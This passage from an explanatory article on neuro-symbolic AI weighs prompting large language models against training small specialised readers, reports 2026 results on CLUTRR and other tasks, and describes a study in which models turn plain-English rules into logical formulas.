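Stein and colleagues accept that prompting isn't always the best choice. A general model may not recognise the symbols of a specialised field at all if the field rarely appears in pretraining data. They recommend fine-tuning there because it needs much less data than training from scratch, and they expect it to be better than prompting in many other cases too. Where computing power is limited, they see a use for small specialised readers made by compressing a general model.

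Whether training is worthwhile depends on how often someone will use the system. Prompting avoids training, but each reading takes a run of a very large model, whereas the usual trained digit reader is a small convolutional network. In the prompted set-up, a Sum-5 example takes five runs of the large model, and a Sum-1024 example would take 1,024. Prompting would probably save effort for someone with a few hundred images to read, but someone with millions would have good reason to train.

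A trained part can also work alongside a general model that stays unchanged, as in Mohsenvand's system for CLUTRR.

### Results with newer models

The 2026 results cover only parts of the 2025 comparison. The best evidence is for CLUTRR, where Chen and Ma had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the facts for a program. Averaged over their four groups of chain lengths, GPT-5.4 got about 79 per cent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 76 per cent. In 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had scored 79 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 76 per cent.

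The match is partly a coincidence, since the two studies used different samples and prompts. Chen and Ma asked for all the facts in a story, which is harder than asking about one pair of people at a time. Still, newer models showed no obvious large improvement. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark, because the rules can't reduce every chain to an answer.

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), which was later extended to newer models, reports a score of 73.2 per cent for GPT-5 on CLUTRR without a program. The scoring was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if any relation in it matched the label. Both results are higher than the trained scores quoted here for systems that read the stories, so general models still have the advantage on CLUTRR.

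The evidence is older for the three tasks that trained systems won. Chen, Vergari and Zhao published their digit results in 2026 but used a model from early 2025. GPT-4o misread only about 3% of digits, so current models may well have closed the gap on Sum-5. Fixing how models report operators could be enough to shrink the formula gap. But on leaves, even a model that read every feature perfectly would name the wrong species wherever the tree is wrong.

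### Who writes the program?

In the 2025 comparison, people supplied the symbols and the program to both sides. Stein and colleagues regard choosing these automatically as the main problem left to solve. In October 2026, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues tested part of this problem in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They asked language models to turn plain-English rules into logical formulas. One such rule is that a car can move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. They then compared the situations each formula allows with those an expert's formula allows.

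If a formula is too loose, the system may give answers that break the rule, while a system that enforces too strict a formula can never give some of the right answers, however well it reads the input. The models often wrote formulas close to the experts', but their success depended on how detailed the description was. When a formula had no syntax errors, its other faults often did little harm to the final predictions. The researchers gave the models a complete list of symbols with their meanings, so the models did not have to work out which symbols a task needs.
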